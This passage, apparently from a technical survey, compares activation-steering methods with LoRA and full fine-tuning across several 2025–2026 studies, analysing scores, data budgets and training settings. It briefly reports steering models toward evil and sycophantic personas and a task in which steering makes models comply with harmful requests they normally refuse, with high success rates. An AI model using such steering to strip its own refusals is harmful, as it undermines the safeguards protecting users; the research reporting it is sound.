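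The two simplest steering methods, difference in means and probe directions, did badly. With 144 examples, LoRA and LoReFT scored at least twice as high as difference in means, except that LoRA scored slightly less than twice as high at layer 20 of the 9B model. If the curves cross just once, in the direction the rule of thumb predicts, they must cross below 144 examples for these concepts. Wu and colleagues varied the number of examples only for ReFT-r1, so their results don't show where, or whether, the curves cross. Probe directions scored even lower than difference in means, although they detected the concepts well. A direction that separates two sets of text doesn't necessarily produce the difference between them when added to the activations.

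ReFT-r1 is a learned steering method that trains one vector for both detection and control. During training, the vector's dot product with each activation measures how strongly the concept is present. The method averages the largest of these readings in a text, multiplies the vector by that average, and adds the result to the activations. Training makes the demonstrations more likely and penalizes the remaining, smaller readings. At test time, ReFT-r1 adds a fixed vector at a chosen strength, just as the difference in means does. Yet its average score was 0.543, against 0.239 for the difference in means. The two methods then differ only in how they find the vector, so the limits of adding a fixed vector cannot fully explain the low score of the difference in means.

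The apparent size of the gap between steering and fine-tuning depends on the statistic. Wu and colleagues also compared each method's score on each concept with the score from steering with a sparse autoencoder's own feature. LoRA won 82.5 percent of these comparisons and ReFT-r1 81.8 percent, though LoRA's average score was 0.07 higher than ReFT-r1's.

The full fine-tuning results are much less certain than the others. To save computation, Wu and colleagues ran it on only 20 concepts per setting, and only on the 2B model. Full fine-tuning updates the whole model, so the layer in the table only indicates which list of concepts was used. The two lists gave scores of 0.637 and 0.714, a difference about as large as the gap between LoRA and LoReFT on that model. Full fine-tuning scored well above the difference in means, but the results are too uncertain to rank it against LoRA or LoReFT.

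### Better-trained steering on the same benchmark

Later methods narrowed or closed the gap to prompting without collecting more demonstrations per concept. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained steering to imitate a prompt's effect on the model's activations. They ran the model twice on a response that expresses the concept, once after a prompt that asks for the concept and once after the plain prompt. Subtracting the second run's activations from the first's gives the shift that the instruction causes at each token.

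These shifts vary greatly in size. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, they were consistently larger at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could turn either toward or away from flattery. A fixed vector pushes equally hard everywhere. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the strength depend on the activation:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

where z is the steering direction, and the learned vector w and number b determine how strongly to push at each token. One version minimizes the squared difference between the steered activations and those the prompt produces. Another maximizes the probability of the response, as ordinary fine-tuning does. They applied each version at a single layer and at all layers.

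The table also gives scores in the two layer-20 settings for RePS, a preference-based training method by members of the *AXBENCH* team. RePS trains the edit to favor a response with the concept over one without it, rather than only making the demonstrations more likely. It can be used to train a steering vector, LoRA or LoReFT.

| Method | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA, trained on demonstrations | 0.641 | 0.602 |
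| LoRA, trained with RePS | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| LoReFT, trained with RePS | 0.805 | 0.757 |
| Fixed vector, trained with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Fixed vector, trained on demonstrations | 0.504 | 0.633 |
| Fixed vector, trained to imitate prompting | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Fixed vectors at all layers, trained to imitate prompting | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Variable-strength vectors at all layers, trained to imitate prompting | 0.871 | 1.120 |

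On the 9B model, a single fixed vector trained with RePS beat every version of LoRA and LoReFT. On the 2B model, LoRA and LoReFT trained with RePS beat the fixed vector by almost 0.2. The budget was the same for both models, so the ranking depends on the model as well as on the amount of data.

The improvement on the 9B model owes far more to the training objective than to variable strength. At one layer, a vector trained to imitate prompting scored 0.903 with fixed strength and 0.900 with variable strength, while one trained on demonstrations scored 0.633 and 0.667. On the 2B model, however, imitating prompting at one layer did worse than training on demonstrations.

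Imitating a prompt at all layers gave the best scores on both models. On the 2B model, it clearly beat prompting because it expressed the concept more strongly. Its average concept rating was 1.06, against 0.72 for prompting, though its rating for answering the instruction was lower, at 1.43 against 1.76. On the 9B model, its lead over prompting was only 0.045. Heyman and Vandeputte list prompting at 1.075 in one table and 1.054 in another, so part of that lead could be noise. The method learns to reproduce the effect of a prompt, so a developer would need an instruction that already works at least some of the time. This extra supervision is easy to produce, but relying on it makes the method more a way to compress or strengthen a prompt than to replace one.

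The difference in means was also weak outside *AXBENCH*. Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models toward evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, using up to 1,000 positive responses per trait, all generated from 20 questions. They compared how strongly the trait appeared when responses were as coherent as those from prompting. Depending on the model, the difference in means at one layer averaged 29 to 35 out of 100, prompting 72 to 96, and the best all-layer method 84 to 96. They included no fine-tuning baseline, but the result suggests that a poor score for the difference in means is weak evidence about what better-trained steering can do.

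The limits of a fixed shift were clearer when the task was to obey a formatting rule, such as writing in lowercase or avoiding commas. On Phi-3-mini, a fixed vector trained on demonstrations and applied at one layer followed 11.6 percent of the rules, no better than the 11.9 percent the model met by chance without steering. Letting the strength vary raised this to 62.8 percent, fixed vectors at all layers reached 61.9 percent, and prompting reached 72.5 percent. The single-layer fixed vector might have done better at another strength, since Heyman and Vandeputte used only a coefficient of 1 in this test.

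Combining prompting with the variable-strength vector raised the figure to 89.8 percent and lowered coherence from 84.6 to 82.2 out of 100. This is stronger evidence than the 2023 experiment that steering can add to another method, because prompting alone had left room for improvement.

### Fine-tuning on the data behind a steering vector

In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on the small datasets they had collected for extracting steering vectors. They tested two models for each of three goals: refusing harmful requests despite jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards), preferring true answers, and reasoning more briefly. For refusal, the positive examples were refusals of harmful requests and the negative examples were helpful answers to ordinary ones. For truthfulness, a judge model sorted 408 responses into 277 truthful and 131 false ones.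 For shorter reasoning, the examples were the shortest and longest 5 percent of a model's solutions to grade-school math problems.

Full fine-tuning on the positive examples moved models toward each goal, but mostly along the same trade-off as steering, with ability on other tasks falling as the target behavior increased. Models refused more jailbreaks but also refused harmless requests, and Mistral 7B's accuracy on unrelated benchmarks dropped sharply. Truthfulness improved modestly, but other abilities again declined somewhat. Reasoning became shorter by about as much as with steering. Rank-1 LoRA had almost no effect on any of the three behaviors.

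The refusal result partly reflects which examples were used for fine-tuning. The steering vector came from both refusals and helpful answers, while the fine-tuning data contained only refusals, so it had no examples of when to answer. *AXBENCH* also discarded the negative examples for its fine-tuning baselines, but each of its positive examples still answered the user's instruction. Mixing ordinary helpful answers into the refusal data would have been an obvious fix that required no new labels.

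Sun and colleagues attribute the failure of rank-1 LoRA to its limited capacity, but their own method casts doubt on this. It converts a steering vector v into weight changes without gradient descent. For each attention head or MLP neuron, it measures how well the component's average output aligns with v, then strengthens the components that point along v, suppresses those that point against it and leaves weakly aligned ones alone. The change to component i is

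ΔWᵢ = λᵢ v kᵢᵀ

where λᵢ sets the size and sign, and kᵢ determines which inputs trigger it. All the heads in a layer share the same v. Placing their changes side by side therefore gives

ΔW = v [λ₁k₁ᵀ, λ₂k₂ᵀ, …]

which is a single column times a single row, or a rank-1 change to the whole attention output matrix. The same holds for the neurons in the MLP's output matrix. The LoRA baseline had rank-1 adapters on both of these matrices in addition to several others, so it could have represented the method's edits exactly.

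On Llama 2 7B Chat, those edits raised the refusal rate under jailbreaks from 49.9 to 88.2 percent, while average accuracy on three unrelated benchmarks fell from 35.5 to 28.0 percent. A suitable rank-1 change therefore existed, but LoRA training didn't find it. One likely reason is that most of the examples were the model's own responses. A model already assigns high probability to its own responses, so training on them gives a weak signal, much as the one-letter answers did in 2023. The learning rate may also have been too low, or the training too short. Sun and colleagues describe a search over 125 initial settings for their own method, followed by a finer one, but no comparable search for LoRA.

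### How much tuning and judges could change the rankings

On *AXBENCH*, edits of the same form score very differently depending on how they are trained. Researchers have trained or computed a fixed vector at layer 20 of the 9B model in at least six ways. The scores were 0.024 for the original supervised steering vector, 0.108 for the probe direction, 0.322 for the difference in means, 0.630 for ReFT-r1, 0.892 for RePS and 0.903 for imitating a prompt. The difference between the highest and lowest scores is nearly twice the gap between prompting and LoRA in the same setting.

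The lowest of these scores is almost certainly due to failed training. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a fixed vector with essentially the same objective and scored 0.633 on the same benchmark, where the first version scored 0.024. On the 2B model, the scores were 0.504 and 0.001. Someone who tested only the first version might have concluded that learned steering vectors don't work.

The fine-tuning baselines may have similar problems. LoRA scored lower on the 9B model than on the 2B model, both with ordinary training and with RePS, while prompting scored much higher on the 9B model. The concepts differed between the two models, so this doesn't prove poor tuning, but it gives reason to doubt that 0.6 is the best LoRA can do with 72 demonstrations. Heyman and Vandeputte took the LoRA and full fine-tuning scores from earlier papers and put their own effort into steering. Their results show that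 good steering can beat those particular baselines, but don't establish that it beats fine-tuning at this budget.

Errors by judge models probably don't explain why prompting beat the original steering methods. In *AXBENCH*, the same judge helped choose each steering strength and then scored the final responses, so steering could be tuned to the judge's preferences. Prompting scored higher without that advantage. Fluency ratings also differ little among the strongest methods. Heyman and Vandeputte found averages between 0.94 and 1.13 out of 2 for prompting and all of their own steering variants. The judge rarely gave full marks for fluency, since even prompted text, produced without altering activations, averaged only about 1.1. Most of the differences in the overall score therefore come from how clearly the concept appears and how well the response answers the instruction.

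The choice of judge matters more when the differences are small or when the judge labels the training data. Sun and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 relabel the 408 truthfulness responses that QwQ-32B had labeled, and the two models agreed on 83.8 percent of them. Rebuilding the edit from the new labels changed Llama 3 8B's truthfulness score from 53.1 to 50.6 percent and its average accuracy on other tasks from 62.7 to 66.3 percent. Both versions scored well above the original model's 40.3 percent on truthfulness, so the improvement was real, but when two methods differ by only two or three points, a different judge could change which one scores higher. The one-point difference between steering and fine-tuning in the 2023 test of reducing sycophancy is too small to show which method is better.

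## Experiments that vary the number of examples

Three 2026 papers compare steering and fine-tuning at several dataset sizes, and their results conflict. In one, LoRA overtakes difference-in-means steering on a 9-billion-parameter model as the number of examples grows, but on a smaller model it already leads with 24 examples. In another, LoRA passes a learned steering method on two of four models at 100 demonstrations, then falls behind again at 450. In the third, steering leads at every dataset size.

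### From 24 to 144 labeled responses

In the broadest comparison, Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods with Gemma 2 2B and 9B on the SteerScope benchmark. SteerScope follows *AXBENCH* in its concepts, scoring and number of training responses per concept (144), but DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the responses. The results below are gains, meaning the overall score (from 0 to 2) minus the unmodified model's score on the same prompts.

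Yang and colleagues reduced the data in two experiments. In one, they trained each method once each on 6, 12, 36, 72 and 144 responses per concept and plotted the gains. On the 9B model, the difference in means reached a fairly large share of its full gain with only a few examples. LoRA, ReFT-r1 and the all-layer vectors trained to imitate a prompt needed more data to approach their full gains. Most methods improved gradually, though not with every increase in data.

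In the other experiment, they trained each method on five random sets of 24 responses and averaged the gains. The table compares those averages with the gains from training on all 144 responses.

| Method | 2B, 24 responses | 2B, 144 responses | 9B, 24 responses | 9B, 144 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.785 | 0.844 | 1.062 | 1.028 |
| All-layer vectors that imitate prompting | 0.628 | 0.947 | 0.914 | 1.180 |
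| LoReFT | 0.534 | 0.877 | 0.587 | 0.917 |
| LoRA | 0.392 | 0.798 | 0.095 | 0.690 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.375 | 0.725 | 0.320 | 0.592 |
| RePS | 0.202 | 0.633 | 0.583 | 0.879 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.103 | 0.449 | 0.233 | 0.576 |
| Difference in means | 0.027 | 0.219 | 0.209 | 0.346 |
| Linear probe direction | 0.005 | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.212 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.071 | 0.079 |

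The two budgets come from different tests. The 144-response gains are the English results of a test across languages, which used different prompts, included only concepts about text, and sampled tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one. Prompting, a simpler fixed instruction and the sparse autoencoder feature use no training examples, and all changed by less than 0.08 between the tests, so much larger changes in other methods probably reflect the extra training data.

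On the 9B model, LoRA is below the difference in means at 24 responses but has twice its gain at 144, so the two curves cross somewhere in between. Linear interpolation puts the crossing near 54 responses, or near 37 on a logarithmic scale. LoRA trains only on the positive half of the data, so these estimates correspond to roughly 19 to 27 demonstrations. They are rough because the curves may bend between the two measurements.

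On the 2B model with 24 responses, LoRA is far ahead of the difference in means, at 0.392 against 0.027. The difference in means barely changes the score at that size, and a control that splits the same examples at random and subtracts the averages changed it by −0.017. If the curves cross on this model, they cross where steering has almost no effect.

The full fine-tuning result makes limited data a less likely explanation for the 9B crossover. Full fine-tuning gained 0.320 from 24 responses, more than the difference in means, although it updates every weight. If having too many parameters explained LoRA's poor result, full fine-tuning should have done worse than LoRA. Yang and colleagues ran full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts, so its exact margin is uncertain. But LoReFT ran on the same 50 concepts as LoRA, with the same rank and four layers, and gained 0.587 from the positive responses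 alone. About a dozen demonstrations were therefore enough for a much better result than LoRA's. LoRA's learning rate was more than five times as high on the 9B model as on the 2B model, which may partly explain its poor result.

The ranking changes again when steering vectors are better trained, using an objective that makes them imitate prompting. These vectors beat LoRA, LoReFT and full fine-tuning on both models, with either 24 or 144 responses. They trail prompting by about 0.15 on each model with 24 responses, but with 144 they lead it by 0.10 on the 2B model and 0.15 on the 9B model. This is the only change of order in the table that occurs on both models. The method still requires a working instruction for the vectors to imitate.

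A steering method can also need more data than fine-tuning. FLAS, which trains a single network to move activations toward whatever concept a text description names, gained 0.171 with 24 responses per concept on the 9B model and 0.854 with 144. It trailed full fine-tuning with the smaller dataset and was well ahead with the larger one, the reverse of the usual pattern. HyperSteer, another network shared across concepts, needed much less data and gained 0.714 with 24 responses per concept. However, both networks learn from many concepts at once. Training on 50 concepts with 24 responses each would provide 1,200 examples, far more than a team with 24 examples of a single behavior has.

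The steering coefficients came from the full-data runs, which could overstate how well steering works with few examples. The results could also understate it, because a noisy vector may work best at a different strength from a precise one, and some concepts may need a larger coefficient than the single one Yang and colleagues used for all of them. LoRA, LoReFT and full fine-tuning did not require choosing a coefficient.

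### From 10 to 450 demonstrations

Contextual steering, the method of Hsu and colleagues, takes its directions from labeled prompts and computes the coefficient from each activation. It acts after every layer, and each layer has its own direction and rule for the coefficient. The coefficients start at zero, so the model initially behaves as usual. Gradient descent then adjusts the rules to make the demonstrations more probable.

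A variable coefficient lets a single direction push different parts of one answer toward opposite sentiments. Hsu and colleagues asked models to return a document in three fields, with two edited versions and an exact copy. The goal was to make one edit negative and the other positive. With ten demonstrations for training and ten more for validation, contextual steering gave both edits the intended sentiment and kept the copy almost perfect. No fixed coefficient could do this, because it would push the entire answer toward one sentiment.

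The main experiment covers 11 tasks and four models. Most of its prompts either leave out the wanted behavior or ask for something else. One coding prompt doesn't name a language, but its demonstrations use C++. Another prompt asks for childlike vocabulary, while its demonstrations use rare and complicated words. Hsu and colleagues tested each trained model on 50 new prompts per task and averaged accuracy over the tasks.

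| Demonstrations | Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Contextual steering | 58.9 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 88.0 |
| 10 | LoRA | 56.8 | 71.7 | 75.5 | 71.0 |
| 10 | ReFT | 59.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 | 77.2 |
| 10 | Fixed-coefficient steering | 51.3 | 65.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| 100 | Contextual steering | 68.5 | 88.6 | 82.7 | 90.8 |
| 100 | LoRA | 75.5 | 87.7 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
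| 100 | ReFT | 74.0 | 87.9 | 87.5 | 79.8 |
| 450 | Contextual steering | 69.6 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 90.1 |
| 450 | LoRA | 68.7 | 86.6 | 82.1 | 87.4 |
| 450 | ReFT | 73.5 | 86.0 | 84.3 | 85.9 |

Fixed-coefficient steering appears only at 10 demonstrations because the search for a coefficient grows quickly with the number of demonstrations. Trying 20 coefficients on 450 prompts would require generating and scoring 9,000 answers for every task.

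With 10 demonstrations, contextual steering beats LoRA by 2 to 17 points on all four models. With 100, LoRA leads by 4.5 points on Llama 3.1 8B and by 7 on Llama 3.2 1B, and trails by about a point on the other two. With 450, contextual steering again beats LoRA on all four. On the smallest model, ReFT leads contextual steering at every number of demonstrations, though by only 0.3 points with 10.

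Each average is based on 550 answers, so the random choice of test prompts alone gives it a standard error of up to about two points. The one-point gaps are therefore too small to establish a ranking. LoRA's decline between 100 and 450 demonstrations is less likely to be due to chance, because its accuracy fell on every model, including by 5.1 points on Llama 3.1 8B and 6.8 on Llama 3.2 1B.

#### The effect of one task

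Much of the early gap comes from a single task, which is to make a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. With 10 demonstrations, contextual steering scored between 65 and 88 percent on this task, while LoRA and ReFT never scored above 2 percent. The demonstrations contain only the opening of a compliant reply. A model that learns to reproduce them may stop after the opening, and a reply gets no credit from the judge unless it carries out the request. LoRA and ReFT probably failed more because the demonstrations were truncated than because there were only 10 of them.

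Removing the task changes the ten-demonstration results considerably:

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual steering | 58.3 | 86.3 | 83.5 | 88.4 |
| LoRA | 62.4 | 78.8 | 82.9 | 77.9 |
| ReFT | 65.1 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 84.9 |
| Fixed-coefficient steering | 52.5 | 64.0 | 74.6 | 75.1 |

Contextual steering and LoRA are now tied on Llama 3.1 8B, and LoRA leads from the start on Llama 3.2 1B. Those are the only two models on which LoRA leads at 100 demonstrations, so the apparent crossover between 10 and 100 is largely due to the harmful-request task.

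LoRA also seems to have learned the harmful-requests task with 100 demonstrations. Its average on Llama 3.1 70B was 89.6 across all 11 tasks. If it had still scored zero on harmful requests, its average on the other ten would have had to be 98.6, and those ten include a programming task on which it scored 67 with 10 demonstrations. Part of the steep rise in LoRA's curve therefore probably comes from one task going from complete failure to some success.

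When the harmful-request task is excluded, LoRA with just 10 demonstrations beats fixed-coefficient steering by 3 to 15 points on all four models. The rule of thumb would most favor plain steering when there are this few demonstrations. LoRA was also at a disadvantage in this test because steering had many more labels.

#### The effect of the labeled prompts

Unlike LoRA and ReFT, contextual steering also learned from labeled prompts, about 300 in a typical task and 75 for harmful requests. An experiment with random directions shows how much these prompts contributed, because contextual steering with a random direction learns only from the same demonstrations as LoRA.

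| Method, with 10 demonstrations | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual steering, probe direction | 58.9 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 88.0 |
| Contextual steering, random direction | 46.5 | 72.4 | 63.1 | 65.6 |
| LoRA | 56.8 | 71.7 | 75.5 | 71.0 |

Although these averages include the harmful-request task, which hurts LoRA, LoRA still wins with equal data by 5 to 12 points on the three Llama models and roughly ties on Qwen. Contextual steering's advantage with 10 demonstrations therefore depends on the labeled prompts, and the variable coefficient alone doesn't produce it. The method still works with random directions, which is notable because a random direction with a fixed coefficient averaged only 23 to 36 percent.

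Using the labels is reasonable because they are much easier to produce than demonstrations, but they change what the crossover means. Counting the equally large validation sets, LoRA used 200 demonstrations at the middle budget, while contextual steering used 20 at the smallest budget, plus the labeled prompts. If each demonstration and each labeled prompt counts as one item, LoRA used fewer items. It also scored higher on all four models, by 1.2 points on Qwen, 1.6 on Llama 3.1 70B, 3.6 on Llama 3.1 8B and 16.6 on Llama 3.2 1B.

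Demonstrations and labels don't cost the same, so a team would do better to compare total prices than the number of items. Moving LoRA from 10 to 100 demonstrations adds 180 demonstrations, while finding a steering direction takes about 300 labels. If a demonstration costs more than 1.7 times as much as a label, contextual steering is cheaper on Qwen and Llama 3.1 70B, where the two methods give nearly the same results. On Llama 3.2 1B, the extra demonstrations improve accuracy so much that price may not determine which method to choose.

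Writing an instruction takes less work than either contextual steering or LoRA. On the ten tasks other than harmful requests, prompts that stated the wanted behavior averaged 86.8 percent on Qwen, slightly above contextual steering's 86.3 percent. On Llama 3.2 1B, prompting averaged 55.9 percent, below both contextual steering and LoRA. Ten demonstrations therefore worked better than an instruction on the weaker model, which often failed to follow the instruction.

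#### The effect of rank

If LoRA struggles with little data because it has too many parameters, reducing its rank should help. Hsu and colleagues used rank 1, the smallest possible, in their main comparison and repeated the ten-demonstration experiment with ranks 4 and 8. The averages for these ranks leave out the harmful-request task.

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Mean |
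|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 62.4 | 78.8 | 82.9 | 77.9 | 75.5 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 67.9 | 84.2 | 76.4 | 81.6 | 77.5 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 63.4 | 79.0 | 83.3 | 76.3 | 75.5 |
| ReFT, rank 1 | 65.1 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 84.9 | 75.1 |
| ReFT, rank 4 | 55.6 | 80.8 | 72.1 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| ReFT, rank 8 | 56.8 | 80.1 | 73.1 | 64.2 | 68.6 |

LoRA's mean accuracy did not change when its parameter count increased eightfold. ReFT got worse at higher ranks, mainly on Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.2 1B. The higher-rank runs also used a learning rate one-third as large, so the test does not isolate the effect of rank. Still, it gives little support to the idea that LoRA's parameter count limits its accuracy with 10 demonstrations. Choosing the best rank for each model would have narrowed contextual steering's lead on Qwen from 7.5 points to 2.1.

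### Steering ahead at every size

The most favorable result for steering comes from a test of truthfulness. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, steered the attention mechanism, which decides how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Each attention head, one of several parallel units in a layer, gives every token a query vector q and a key vector k. The head compares the query of token i with the key of an earlier token j:

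score = (q_i·k_j)/√m

where m is the length of the two vectors. Higher scores mean more attention. Adding λr to every query, with r a difference in means and λ its coefficient, changes the score by λ(r·k_j)/√m. If that change were equal for all earlier tokens, attention would stay the same. Because it differs from token to token, steering also shifts attention, sometimes away from facts the model needs. In one example, a steered model claimed that a math problem didn't state the price of a pizza when it did.

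Their method, SKOP, removes the parts of r that cause the most harmful shifts. It first runs the unmodified model on ordinary tasks and finds the few tokens that together receive 80 percent of a head's attention. It then finds the directions in which those tokens' keys differ most from the other tokens' keys, and removes those directions from r. It does this only in the 20 percent of heads where r would disrupt attention most.

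Luo and colleagues compared plain query steering, SKOP and LoRA on TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B, varying the number of examples. Both steering methods scored higher than LoRA at every size. As the number of examples grew, the average score on four general ability benchmarks, covering reasoning, mathematics and instruction following, fell steadily with LoRA but stayed fairly stable with SKOP.

Their main comparison shows the size of these effects. The ability scores in the table are averages over models trained for truthfulness and for three other behaviors.

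| Method | Truthfulness score | General ability | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 46.1 | 59.6 | 75.2 |
| LoRA | 55.4 | 34.2 | 29.0 |
| Plain query steering | 66.1 | 26.6 | 22.5 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 55.5 | 66.6 |

Plain steering damaged ability more than LoRA did here, so SKOP's good ability scores come from its projection. The projection needs its own data, and Luo and colleagues used 4,000 examples of ordinary tasks to find the directions to remove. Those examples need no truthfulness labels, and 250 were enough to preserve much more ability than plain steering did.

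The LoRA baseline is probably weaker than it could be. Luo and colleagues trained it at rank 16 on the query and key matrices alone. The experiments on linear attention described earlier suggest that changes to these matrices may have to be larger than changes to value and output matrices to affect behavior as much. Larger changes could also do more harm to other abilities. The researchers searched for the steering strength that maximized performance on each target behavior, but they used a standard configuration for LoRA, which they present as a reference point rather than an exhaustive test of fine-tuning. LoRA lost 46 points on grade-school mathematics while gaining 9 points on truthfulness, which suggests that something in the data or training settings was unsuitable.

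LoRA also trailed SKOP on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA that needs no judge model, so the judge is not the main reason LoRA fell behind. LoRA raised Llama's accuracy from 72.0 to 75.0 percent, while SKOP raised it to 84.2. The differences were smaller on Gemma 9B, where the unmodified model scored 83.5 percent, LoRA 83.9 and SKOP 86.4. As in the 2023 sycophancy experiments, a one-letter answer suits steering better than it suits training on demonstrations.

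### How soon steering levels off

In SteerScope, even the difference in means kept improving after the first few examples, which only partly fits the usual argument for switching to fine-tuning, that steering stops improving by then. On the 9B model, 24 responses gave it about 60 percent of the gain it got from 144. The formula for averaging noise predicts roughly this ratio for a fairly noisy contrast. With a noise-to-signal ratio of 25, a vector from 12 examples of each kind has a cosine of 0.57 with the true direction, which is 66 percent of the 0.86 for a vector from 72 of each. The gain in behavior need not be proportional to the cosine, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but it suggests that less noise in the averages could account for most of the improvement.

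Vectors trained by gradient descent level off at very different rates. With 24 responses on the 9B model, the vectors that imitate prompting reached 77 percent of their full gain, RePS 66 percent and ReFT-r1 only 40 percent. On the 2B model, the same three methods reached 66, 32 and 23 percent, compared with 12 percent for the difference in means, 49 percent for LoRA and 61 percent for LoReFT. ReFT-r1 needed more data than LoReFT to approach its own ceiling, even though it trains a single vector and has far fewer parameters than LoReFT's rank-4 edits at four layers. These percentages combine results from the two tests, but the gaps among the learned methods are large.

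Contextual steering's accuracy levels off with fewer demonstrations on the larger models. Going from 10 to 100 demonstrations raised accuracy by 2.1 points on Qwen and 2.8 on Llama 3.1 70B, and going from 100 to 450 changed it by less than a point on either model. On Llama 3.2 1B, the same two increases raised it by 9.6 and 1.1 points. Hsu and colleagues kept the directions from the original labeled prompts throughout, so these results show only how many demonstrations it takes to learn the coefficients. Computing new directions from more labels might have raised accuracy further.

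How well steering eventually performs depends at least as much on how researchers train the vector. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to train a fixed vector on the 72 demonstrations per concept in *AXBENCH*. The first two rows of the paper's table are earlier results.

| Training method | 2B, layer 10 | 9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient held at 1 | 0.072 | 0.024 |
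| Coefficient varied at random in training, then chosen by search | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| Coefficient learned with the vector | 0.736 | 0.821 |
| Coefficient learned, vector added to four prompt tokens only | 0.758 | 0.859 |
| The same, trained on preferences between response pairs | 0.803 | 0.905 |

With the same number of demonstrations, better training turns a useless vector into one that beats the LoRA and LoReFT scores reported earlier for these settings, which were at most 0.701 on the 2B model and 0.777 on the 9B model. If scores were plotted against the number of demonstrations, fine-tuning would be ahead of the vector in the first row almost from the start. The vector in the third row would already be ahead of fine-tuning at 72 demonstrations, though more data might reverse that.

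Learning the coefficient makes a difference because the shift applied to an activation is the product αv, where v is the vector being trained. One training update changes that product by

(Δα)v + α(Δv) + (Δα)(Δv)

When α stays at 1, only Δv remains. Bao and colleagues' optimizer changes each number by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the raw gradient, so a vector that starts very small may not reach a useful length in a short run. They derive that α should start in proportion to √n and the entries of v in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the width of the activation. For a width of 2,304, if α starts at √n = 48, an update to v moves the activation 48 times as far as it would with α at 1.

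This approach also needs less data because training sets the coefficient, so a new concept does not require a separate search in which a judge scores outputs at many strengths. Bao and colleagues still had to choose learning rates and starting sizes, but they chose them using three development concepts and reused the settings for the rest.

### Why the studies disagree

In these experiments, a smaller dataset usually also meant less training. A training run goes through the data a set number of times and updates the parameters after each batch of examples. With the same number of passes and the same batch size, less data means fewer updates. The table gives the number of updates implied by the published settings, assuming that Yang and colleagues used the same settings for small datasets.

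| Experiment and method | Training data | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues, LoRA | 10 demonstrations | up to 8 |
| | 100 demonstrations | up to 80 |
| | 450 demonstrations | up to 360 |
| Yang and colleagues, LoRA | about 12 demonstrations | up to 24 |
| | 72 demonstrations | 48 |
| Yang and colleagues, ReFT-r1 | 24 responses | 12 |
| | 144 responses | 72 |
| Yang and colleagues, vectors that imitate prompting | about 12 demonstrations | at least 180 |
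| | 72 demonstrations | at least 1,080 |

Eight updates may not be enough to train LoRA, whose correction starts at zero. Contextual steering also had only eight, but it started with a direction already found from labeled prompts and had to learn only how strongly to apply it. In SteerScope, the vectors that imitate prompting had at least seven times as many updates as LoRA at the small budget and did far better, though their richer training signal surely helped too. Researchers would have to tune the number of passes for each method at each budget to separate the effect of scarce data from that of a short training run. More passes over 10 demonstrations could help LoRA or make it memorize them.

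Long runs have a different problem, which may explain why LoRA got worse between 100 and 450 demonstrations. Hsu and colleagues kept the version of each model that assigned the highest probability to the validation responses. That version isn't always the best at the task, because a model can do the task well without matching the reference wording. Their steering results show that this can happen. Average accuracy was 32 to 49 percent when they chose a single fixed coefficient by how well the steered model predicted the demonstrations, and 51 to 74 percent when they chose it by judging the model's own answers.

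The studies also apply LoRA to different matrices and at different ranks. Yang and colleagues trained the attention output matrices of four layers at rank 4. Hsu and colleagues trained the MLP output matrices of every layer at rank 1, and Luo and colleagues trained the query and key matrices of every layer at rank 16. None of them adapted most of a model's matrices together, which is common practice. The steering methods differ just as much, from a difference in means at one layer to trained vectors at every layer, so a crossover between one pair of methods is weak evidence about another pair.

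The task can matter more than any of these factors. With the same 10 demonstrations and the same models, fixed-coefficient steering beat LoRA on all four models when the goal was to use rare and complicated words, scoring 93 percent to LoRA's 20 on Llama 3.1 70B. LoRA won on all four when the goal was to translate an English quotation into both Chinese and French, with 97 percent against 48 on Llama 3.1 70B. A more ornate style requires a similar change throughout the answer, whereas the translation has to finish in one language and then switch to the other.

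## Large training sets and reinforcement learning

When researchers trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning on thousands of problems, the vectors recovered most, and sometimes all, of the improvement that came from training weights. This result conflicts with the rule of thumb, which should be most reliable when data are plentiful, because a fixed vector should stop improving long before fine-tuning does. Steering vectors fell clearly behind fine-tuning when training had to teach a model something it didn't already know, even though that training set had only ten images.

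### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze four language models and trained one steering vector per layer. Each vector starts at zero, and the model adds it to the activation of every token. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or about 131,000 numbers in total.

During training, the model writes 16 to 128 solutions to each problem. A solution earns a reward r of 1 if it puts the correct answer in a box, and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is

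a = r − r̄

where r̄ is the average reward for all solutions to that problem. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

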